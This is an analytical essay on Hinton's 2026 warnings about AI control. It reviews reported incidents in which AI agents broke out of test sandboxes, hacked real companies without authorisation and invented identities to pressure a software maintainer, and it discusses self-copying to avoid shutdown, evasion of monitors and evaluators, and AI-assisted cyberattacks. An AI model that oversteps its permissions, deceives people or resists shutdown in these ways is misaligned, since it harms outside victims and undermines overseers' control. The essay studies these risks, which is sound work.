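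The models usually pursued a narrow task much too far. They were trying to get flags, or in OpenAI's case a score, and used other people's computers to do it. Some of OpenAI's agents adopted other agents' goals, but those goals also concerned the test. No published account describes a model whose goal was to hurt anyone.

This probably limited the damage, but it doesn't protect people when harming them helps with the task. Mythos 5 showed no sign of malice toward the software maintainer it deceived, but it needed the maintainer's approval.

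### Whether the fault lies in the tests

Some commentators thought the incidents revealed more about testing than about AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objected that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting. On the British test, the firm's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argued that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but that people can easily set them up to attack. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* called the attack on Hugging Face more a "containment story" than an attacker story.

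The objection is right about a lot. How a model behaves when it has just been told to hack a company is a poor guide to how it behaves when answering emails. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Proper isolation would have prevented most of the harm, and testers can provide it without first solving alignment.

But the testers had asked the models to attack particular targets, and that didn't give them permission to attack anyone else they could reach. McKerchar likewise warns that authorising an attack on one target "does not bound where it goes". Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company without authorisation and continued. Opus 4.7 identified its victim as real and treated the attack as authorised. A fault in the test can't explain these decisions, because the models had already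 detected that fault.

Some milder incidents also occurred without any instruction to hack. OpenAI reports that on 13 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file, could not find it and used someone else's exposed login to search for it on Hugging Face. Two weeks later, other agents used six exposed logins to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection between this activity and the July attack. In a business simulation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical.

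None of these is nearly as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. They suggest that the hacking instructions and missing filters explain much of why the summer's incidents were so severe, while AI systems' willingness to overstep limits to complete a task is more widespread. It is still unclear how widespread, because companies have examined the spectacular cases much more closely than the ordinary ones.

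### Why the disclosures came together

The earliest incident in the table happened in January, another in April, Gemini's in May, and the others with public dates in July. But readers learned of a new one every few days between 16 July and 5 August, which made it look as if AI models had suddenly started breaking into things.

The disclosures came close together largely because one led to another. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old records, and within a week Anthropic had notified Irregular. By the end of the month Irregular was notifying its other clients, including Meta and Google. Six of the eight cases in the table came to light through this retrospective work. Only the attack on Hugging Face and the British test prompted investigations when they happened, and two events are too few to show a trend.

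The cluster of dates reflects when people looked. It is a poor guide to how often such events occur, and it is not evidence that they are rare. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed that it had been broken into, so without the search the public would probably never have heard of these break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed a case. By early August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews, but many organisations that run AI agents have not said whether they have looked.

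According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in a report published in May, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In these incidents, agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done. The 44 incidents include much more than break-ins, so they are not directly comparable with the eight cases here, but they show that the underlying behaviour was well known before July.

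METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Logging would help most in estimating how often incidents happen, provided that companies also recorded how many runs gave a model an opportunity to misbehave. A count of incidents alone can rise because models are behaving worse, because companies are running more of them or because someone has started checking.

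### What Hinton could have known

Before Hinton spoke on 5 August, public reports had described one clear escape, by OpenAI's agents, and one model, Opus 4.7, that had knowingly attacked a real company. AISI had also published its report on the fake identities. Hinton's remark that AIs were "doing things people did not intend them to do" was true of all these cases and more cautious than many of the headlines.

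The most hopeful evidence available that day was that the newest of Anthropic's three models had stopped by itself. The September reruns later showed that this was mostly luck. Anthropic had also not yet changed its explanation, and AISI had not yet replayed the attack.

The public also learned the details of OpenAI's case later, including how many agents had recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Most of what emerged after 5 August therefore made the models look worse than they had when Hinton spoke. The main exceptions were Irregular's explanation, which linked the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google to one supplier's mistakes, and Google's report that Gemini had stopped each time.

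## Whether smarter AI is harder to control

Hinton did not base his warning only on the summer's incidents. He has a general argument that control will weaken as AI improves, which he gave at Ai4 in a few sentences and filled in over the autumn. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are getting smarter, and will probably end up smarter than people.
2. As they get smarter, they form more complex intentions, including subgoals that nobody gave them.
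3. They also get better at escaping control.
4. So people will not be able to keep control of them just by outthinking them.

The argument has a gap, because a system could be far smarter than people, and able to escape, but still do what people want. Hinton addressed this in Toronto in November, when he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). With that added, his conclusion is that people will lose control unless they find a way to make these systems want the right things.

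Hinton presented much of this argument to politicians. On 16 September he addressed a private briefing for senators of both parties. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Senator Bernie Sanders convened the briefing, and the other announced speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Ma reports that Hinton told journalists afterwards that Congress may have only a year left to impose safety measures. He gave *The Atlantic* a fuller version of the argument the following week.

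The Toronto remarks come from the Hinton Lectures, held from 9 to 11 November. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists Hinton as host and Paul Christiano as lecturer. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### What "intention" means for a model

Hinton's argument requires AI to have intentions only in a limited sense. A model intends a result if it plans towards it, tries another route when one fails, and stops once it has succeeded. In this sense, a chess program intends to win its opponent's queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It works whether or not the system is conscious, and it doesn't imply malice.

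Claude Mythos 5's behavior in the British test is a fairly clear example. The model first tried permitted methods, then looked for a software project to corrupt, then invented people to put pressure on its maintainer. These steps have little in common except that each might have led to the flag.

The replay of that attack is harder to explain this way. Mythos 5 carried on even when its notes stated that the attack would not lead to the flag. A system pursuing only the flag would have dropped the attack. Current models seem partly to pursue goals and partly to continue whatever they have started. That can be just as dangerous, but it isn't quite what Hinton describes.

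Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN at Ai4 that the models behind the break-ins were amoral, not evil. He said they "didn't know they're cheating" and were just trying to complete their goals. He was probably right that there was no malice, but he was wrong about what the models knew, at least in OpenAI's case. Evidence that OpenAI published three weeks after he spoke shows that many of the agents had written that the attack was unauthorised.

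### Where subgoals come from

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a long calculation by Friday, and it estimates a 30% chance that an administrator will switch off its machine on Wednesday for maintenance. If the agent does nothing, it has a 70% chance of finishing. If it copies itself to another machine before Wednesday without permission, the chance rises to 95%, so it will copy itself. It only has to work out that the calculation won't finish if the machine is off. It doesn't need to fear being switched off or to have been given the goal of staying on.

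The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because computing power, money, access and freedom from interference are useful for most purposes. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Hinton's worry extends beyond badly chosen goals, since even a harmless goal can give a system a reason to resist being stopped.

Greater intelligence makes this more likely in one respect, because a weaker agent might not realise that the maintenance was due or know how to copy itself. But the example also depends on the agent caring about nothing except finishing. Copying itself improves its chances by 25 percentage points, so if following the rules mattered to it more than a quarter as much as finishing, it would leave the administrator alone. A cleverer agent with the same priorities would make the same choice, unless it found a way to gain more by breaking the rules. Intelligence therefore mainly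 determines which subgoals a system can find, while whether it adopts them depends on what else it cares about.

Hinton's own example also suggests that a smarter system can be safer, perhaps more strongly than he intended. In Ma's account, a hypothetical AI is given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

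But that only removes the danger of misunderstanding. A system may understand what people meant and still disregard it. Several of OpenAI's agents and Claude models recognised that they were exceeding their permission, so misunderstanding was not the whole problem even in July.

Hinton also argues that a benevolent AI could take control. If it is much smarter than people, he told *The Atlantic*, it will often do so "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is probably the most realistic version of his argument. People already hand over tasks to software that does them better, and a system that had to keep waiting for slow human decisions would have a reason to work around them. That would still be a loss of control, though not necessarily a catastrophe. Hinton described a more frightening possibility in a November interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence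 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. If a superintelligent AI saw people as an obstacle to what it wanted, he said, it "could easily get rid of us".

### Evidence on intentions

The evidence that models already act to preserve themselves is mixed. Ma's article mentions that AI has tried to blackmail a person who threatened its task. The best-known examples come from a staged experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Models read invented company emails, learned that an executive planned to replace them, and threatened to reveal his affair. The experiment showed that models can adopt self-preservation as a subgoal without anyone suggesting it. But Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so it is poor evidence of how often they would act this way in ordinary use.

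The Hugging Face attack is better evidence about subgoals because nobody set it up to produce them. Hinton cited it in his *Atlantic* interview, and Ma's summary of the interview includes the claim that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers. That claim goes further than Wijk and colleagues, who concluded only that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

It is also unclear whether models' intentions become more consistent as the models improve. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) divided models' errors into consistent ones, which go in the same direction each time, and random ones, which vary between attempts at the same task. If more capable models pursued the wrong goals more consistently, the random share of errors should fall. That share grew the longer models spent reasoning and acting, and larger models were more erratic than smaller ones in several settings,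 though not in all. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the persistent pursuit of a bad goal.

This counts against Hinton's claim about increasingly complex intentions. But erratic systems can still do a lot of damage, and OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated attack for days. A group of agents may also be steadier than its members, since others can continue a plan after one agent abandons it.

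### Whether smarter models escape more

AI systems are getting smarter. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This matters for control because escaping takes many steps, and an agent that loses track after ten minutes will rarely complete them all.

Escaping from a sandbox is also mostly an ordinary technical problem. It involves finding and exploiting a software flaw, so a model that gets better at security work in general should get better at escaping too. This part of the argument doesn't assume superintelligence, because a model only has to be good enough at this one kind of work to get out.

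The summer's evidence is consistent with the idea that smarter AI is harder to control. The unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was more capable than OpenAI's commercial models, and the agents used previously unknown flaws, which models from a few years earlier could not have done. But OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent and had accidentally rewarded it for cheating, so it differed in more than capability. The models at Anthropic, Meta and Google did not need the ability to escape, because their test machines were already online.

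The trend in what models try to do is less clear. In AISI's simulated challenges, attempts to attack an outsider became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but nearly disappeared from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that greater intelligence doesn't by itself make models more aggressive, since only one company's models became worse. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and newer models did so in about 30%. Older, less capable Claude models did somewhat better still, so harmful behavior neither rose nor fell steadily with capability.

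The difference between the companies suggests that training greatly affects whether a model misbehaves, which is encouraging because developers choose how to train their models. But these results are only as reliable as the tests, and the newer Claude models suspected more often that they were being tested. Christiano said at the November lectures that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

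### Ability and inclination

Much of the disagreement about these results comes from treating ability and inclination as one thing. Ability is what a model could do if it tried, and inclination is how often it tries. A break-out requires both. The chance of one in a given run is the chance that the model is able to get out, multiplied by the chance that it tries when it is able. These invented figures show how the two can pull in opposite directions:

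| Model | Able to get out | Tries when able | Gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Newer model, better behaved | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Newer model, much better behaved | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |

The newer model tries to escape only a tenth as often as the older one, but it is twice as likely to get out because its ability has grown twentyfold. To keep the risk at 1%, its inclination to escape would also have to fall twentyfold, to 2.5%. If training reduces it further, the smarter model is safer. Hinton's claim that smarter systems will be harder to control therefore depends on whether ability grows faster than inclination falls, and he could be right about ability but wrong about the result.

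Once a model can get out of almost any sandbox, the chance of a break-out depends almost entirely on how inclined it is to try. Making the model more capable hardly changes that chance, but it can make a break-out more harmful, which the table leaves out.

The number of agents also matters, because small chances add up over many agents as they do over many attempted attacks. A rate that looks low in a test of a few hundred runs may be too high for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents.

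Developers can also measure ability more easily than inclination. A tester can ask a model to break out of a practice sandbox and see whether it succeeds, though the model might deliberately do badly. To learn about its inclination, the tester has to see what it does when it thinks the situation is real and nobody is checking. A smarter model is more likely to recognize that it is being tested. So even if training makes models better behaved, developers may find it harder to know by how much.

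Hinton has a related worry about training. Developers make models helpful partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Christiano helped develop, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Field quotes Hinton as saying that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". The two look alike when the rater can tell good work from bad, but a model that can produce work that only looks good can earn high ratings without pursuing the intended goals. This presumably gets easier as the model becomes more capable than the person rating it.

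### Whether control requires outthinking the system

At the November lectures, Hinton compared humans supervising a superintelligent AI to a five-year-old child supervising an extremely tough adult, and said the difference in intelligence could be much greater than that. He also said that few examples exist in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

The comparison mixes intelligence with power. A five-year-old can't control an adult partly because the adult is stronger, has money and can leave. An adult locked in a room by a child who held the key would be in a much weaker position, though the adult might well talk the child into opening the door.

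Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have both worked at Princeton, make a more careful version of this objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can limit a system's power however intelligent it is. Requiring two signatures for a large payment, for example, limits what a bank's accountants can do, however clever they are. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is ordinary engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task needs, auditing what it does, monitoring it as it runs, and installing fail-safes that halt it when something goes wrong. Other AI systems can help with this.

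Several incidents support them. AISI caught Mythos 5 because an ordinary security alarm detected data leaving its systems, without anyone having to guess the model's plan. Anthropic found that clear instructions and a way to quit would probably have prevented some of its break-ins. The companies had not taken these easy measures.

OpenAI's case is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they got out through flaws its engineers did not know about, in effect outthinking them. Several layers of protection help only if they fail separately. If three independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through, but if one flaw opens all three, one in ten does. A more capable model is better at finding such a flaw. OpenAI's staff also saw warnings and let the runs continue. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call that a management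 failure, but fail-safes are of limited use if managers ignore them.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hinton less than it first appears. He ruled out controlling AI by outthinking it, and they propose controlling it by other means. The main difference is over whether people will keep power away from very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, while Hinton, in effect, expects the systems to gain power anyway, partly because people find them so useful. Narayanan and Kapoor seem mostly right about present systems, because better-run tests would have prevented most of the harm. Nobody has evidence either way about systems much smarter than people, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case there depends on companies being more careful than they were this summer.

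Auditing and monitoring also depend on people understanding what they examine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the research group AI Futures Project, raised this with a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In his testimony (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI will carry out the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on explanations written by AI to know what was going on. The board could still dismiss its managers, but only if somebody told it that something was wrong. AISI reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are already becoming harder to oversee.

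### The kill switch

The simplest way to control a system without outthinking it is to switch it off. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but a fellow Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it. Paul said Congress needed more facts and asked whether every search engine would need a kill switch. Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), which does not give his reasons.

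According to Gibbs, Christiano argued in Toronto that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Somebody has to be willing to shut the system down, and this confusion could delay that decision until it was too late.

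This is plausible for a very capable system, and it doesn't require breaking any technical barrier. Mythos 5 attempted something similar on a tiny scale when it used fake identities to discredit the student who had warned about its code. But shutting models down still works today. OpenAI and AISI both stopped their agents once they decided to, and were delayed only because they hadn't noticed, or hadn't understood, what the agents were doing. So a kill switch is probably worth having, even if Hinton is right that it will eventually fail.

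### Fei-Fei Li's objection

On the Ai4 panel, Fei-Fei Li objected to what she called "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", though Egan reports that she also found "total utopian talk" unhelpful. She called AI a powerful tool and said every tool is a double-edged sword, which does harm if people don't use it the right way.

Calling AI a tool fits much of what happened. People chose to run hacking tests with safeguards off, left machines connected to the internet and set impossible tasks. The description also keeps responsibility on those people, while talk of rogue systems can obscure it. But an ordinary tool does not pick its own target. Irregular's customers asked for an attack on a fictional company, and the models chose real ones. Mythos 5 selected a software project that nobody at AISI had mentioned.

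Li may mean that developers should build AI so that it remains a tool, a sensible aim that Hinton could largely accept. Her complaint about fear-mongering concerns how people talk about the danger and doesn't show that the danger is small. Hinton replied on the panel that there could be problems later unless people worry about these things now.

### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much blunter. On Ezra Klein's podcast in September, he said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in *The Guardian* the next month, and Constantin reports both the attack and the reply.

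Hinton has made bad predictions, but "all" is an exaggeration. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He was wrong, which is a reason to distrust his timing. Hinton replied that the idea of AI agents communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction until recently, "and it's all happened". That fairly describes OpenAI's message board, although he does not seem to have made a dated forecast of it that anyone could check.

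Hinton said that his extinction estimate was meant only to point to a serious risk, not to predict anything specific. He compared it to a bus that nobody would board after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he also considers the risk of losing control significant, while accepting that experts are guessing at the odds.

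So Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis in the usual sense, because there is no record of past superintelligent systems from which to calculate a rate. Other experts' figures have the same problem. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano said in Toronto that if AI development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions and people who wanted to stop them couldn't. The summer's incidents don't come close to supporting a number that high, although Christiano considers them roughly what one might expect shortly before something much worse.

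The bus comparison holds up fairly well against this objection, because its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Most people would also refuse to board if the risk were 1%. The comparison is less useful as a guide to policy, since people lose little by staying off a bus, whereas slowing AI down could delay new medicines and other benefits. That decision depends heavily on whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and nobody knows which it is. Huang said in the same interview that AI companies that lack control of their systems should not release them, so he accepts that control matters but disputes how much weight Hinton's guess deserves.

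## The prediction of more cyberattacks

Hinton's forecast of cyberattacks should be easier to check than his estimate of extinction, because cyberattacks already happen and people investigate them. But as Egan reported it, he predicted only "lots of nasty cyberattacks", without giving a number, date or kind of attack. Taken literally, this was almost certain to come true, since criminals and governments carried out many such attacks every year before AI could help them. The prediction is informative only if it means that AI will make attacks more common or more harmful.

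AI could lead to more cyberattacks in three ways. An AI system could attack somebody without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. People could use AI to help them attack. Or attackers could turn a victim's own AI tools against it. Hinton probably meant the first two, since he had been talking about the summer's incidents and also described an AI-driven worm. In his published remarks from Ai4, he didn't mention the third, which played a part in the biggest theft of the autumn.

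Different kinds of AI cyberattack need different remedies. Better training could stop a model from attacking strangers on its own initiative, but a criminal may use a model without that training. Training and filters may not protect a company whose AI tool takes orders from an intruder using an employee's computer.

### The attacker's advantage

Hinton's reason for expecting more attacks was that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here are some examples:

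| Chance that one attempt works | Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

A defender who has a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt still has a 63% chance of suffering a break-in over 1,000 attempts. Halving each attempt's chance of success, for instance by repairing some flaws, reduces the risk to 39%. Noticing the attacker and cutting them off after 100 attempts instead reduces it to about 10%. AI could make the problem worse by making attempts easier. If an attacker can make 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the defender has to make each one ten times less likely to work to keep the risk at 63%.

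The formula is only a rough guide to any particular company's risk, because real attempts are not independent. If a thousand attempts all rely on a flaw that the defender has already repaired, they will all fail. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

Hinton's slogan also leaves out that a serious theft usually takes several steps. An attacker who must complete them all unnoticed has to succeed every time, as the defender does in Hinton's slogan. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each one undetected. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A defender with only a 20% chance of catching each step would therefore stop about two-thirds of attacks, provided that catching one step is enough to end the attack.

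The slogan works better for the economy as a whole than for a single company. A thief willing to rob any company can try thousands and needs only one with poor defences. A well-defended company may be fairly safe even as the total number of thefts rises.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement.

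Binance published an incident report on 3 November, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. It started in June with a tampered programming tool, which one of the engineers working on Binance's wallets had downloaded. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

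In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They invented a company, interviewed him and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. In four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, and then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

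Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attackers did. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal called the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

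Segal is probably right that the attackers could have managed most of the steps without AI. The FBI holds the same group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. But the attackers may still have used AI. They gained the second engineer's trust partly with a social media account full of personal photos and videos, and Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, wondered whether AI had fabricated these. There may never be an answer, because the attackers' software destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to Binance's chief executive.

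It is also unclear how much the internal AI tool contributed. The published accounts say it helped the attackers reach two more computers, but not what it did or whether they could have reached those computers without it. Landymore's headline blames the theft on employees' "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language requests. The engineer in June clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool, but he could have made the same mistake while looking for any other popular program.

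Some commentators assumed that AI had done much more. Before Binance published its findings, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) acknowledged in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that nobody had confirmed the use of AI. He still thought an AI hacking tool was likely, because the thieves had broken into one of the world's leading exchanges. This is weak evidence, since a patient group with a convincing job offer can also get into a well-defended company.

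The money laundering also looked like the work of AI, but Greig reports that Tom Robinson, co-founder of the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Elliptic, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than an AI agent. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds.

The theft fits Hinton's slogan well in one way. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during the year. Those threats were probably not all comparable to the October attack, but if they had been, Binance would have stopped 98% of such attacks and still lost $6.3 billion.

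The slogan fits badly in other ways. Binance caught the attackers at the first step and could have stopped them if it had recognised that they would go after the engineer's colleagues. Even after the attackers succeeded once, they didn't keep everything they took. By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

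The most useful precautions in this case also have little to do with AI. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer the user can delete afterwards. He also thinks companies should promise not to punish employees who report a mistake they made while job hunting. Otherwise, an engineer who suspects an interviewer was a fraud has a reason to stay quiet.

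### Other attacks that used AI

The best-known earlier case of people using AI for cyberattacks is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

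Several security researchers were sceptical, including Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers or check its account. Anthropic said that the attackers relied mostly on existing hacking tools, and that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. The 80% to 90% figure also doesn't show that the attack depended on AI, because an AI agent can do most of the work in an attack that skilled people would have carried out anyway, just more slowly.

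The main change so far may be that attacks are faster. Lee describes one that Google disclosed in September 2026. The attacker, who had already got into a cloud system, used AI to plan, build and run a large operation to steal credentials in less than six hours. A defender who reviews alerts once a day could easily miss an attack like that until it was over.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable official count of such attacks. The closest thing is a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its summary *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) links AI to more than $600 million of cryptocurrency thefts in the first months of the year, through fake voices and videos, deceptive messages and automated searches for flaws. But an AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view. It dates from April, so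 it can't show any change since Hinton spoke. It also attributes whole thefts to AI, though the attackers could probably have carried out some of them without it.

The figures on cryptocurrency theft in general are better, but they do not separate out thefts involving AI. Greig cites a finding by Chainalysis, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, that North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of losses from such hacks in 2026. North Korea's average reported haul per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. Much of that increase could come from better planning, richer targets or a few enormous thefts, since a single theft the size of Binance's can greatly raise a year's average.

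Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told the Oxford Union in November that the cryptocurrency industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Without a comparable figure for earlier years, this rate of more than 1,000 a year doesn't show whether hacks are becoming more common. Zhao was also speaking a week after the theft, which gave him an obvious reason to present hacking as the whole industry's problem.

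### How well models can attack

The evidence that models are getting better at attacking is much stronger than the evidence that attacks have increased. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, provides a useful baseline. In May 2026, seven models had up to two hours for each of its 898 tasks, with the usual safety filters off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 came next with 54, and no other model solved more than 15.

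Standard defences, such as loading a program at unpredictable places in memory, would have stopped most of these attacks. Wang and colleagues had switched those defences off. When they switched them on and reran the tasks that the two best models had solved, Mythos Preview still succeeded at 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 at 21 of its 120.

By November the scores were much higher. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026).

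The best reported score nearly tripled in six months, but the real improvement may be smaller. The May scores exclude flags that a model captured through an unintended route, but OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check for this in July. Including those flags raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 tasks (25%). If OpenAI still scored the test that way in November, it is fairer to compare its 48.5% with 25%, which means the best score roughly doubled. OpenAI may also have given its models more time, which can raise scores. Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past two hours when Wang and colleagues let it run for up to six.

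AISI has tested models on something closer to a complete attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. There were 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time.

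Tests by an independent government body are probably the best single piece of evidence for Hinton's prediction. Within a few months, models went from never solving the problem to always solving it. A model that can break into a well-defended network on its own could let people carry out attacks they lack the skill for.

However, AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and safeguards can make a big difference in released models. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the model before it took any action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an attack in the rest. Criminals would therefore need to get around the filters, steal a model or use one without filters. Filters are much less useful against people who run freely downloadable models on their own machines, and those models are improving too.

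Not every test shows models doing so well. BB Arena, an independent benchmark, gives them 100 practice websites and other online services to attack, without source code or hints. It counts one as solved only if the model completes all four stages of an attack. In late November, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with only 22 solved, just ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21. Some models may have scored badly partly because they refused to attack.

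### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In OpenAI's clearest result so far, its automated system identified 1,724 security flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The system built working attacks for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same setup. At least 10 of the attack techniques were previously unknown, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

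The system also wrote a repair for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI reported in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that the whole run cost $1.2 million, and Kovacs (2026) calculated in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that this was roughly $1,280 per flaw. That is cheap for software as widely used as Linux, and would also be cheap for a government that had a comparable model and wanted to attack.

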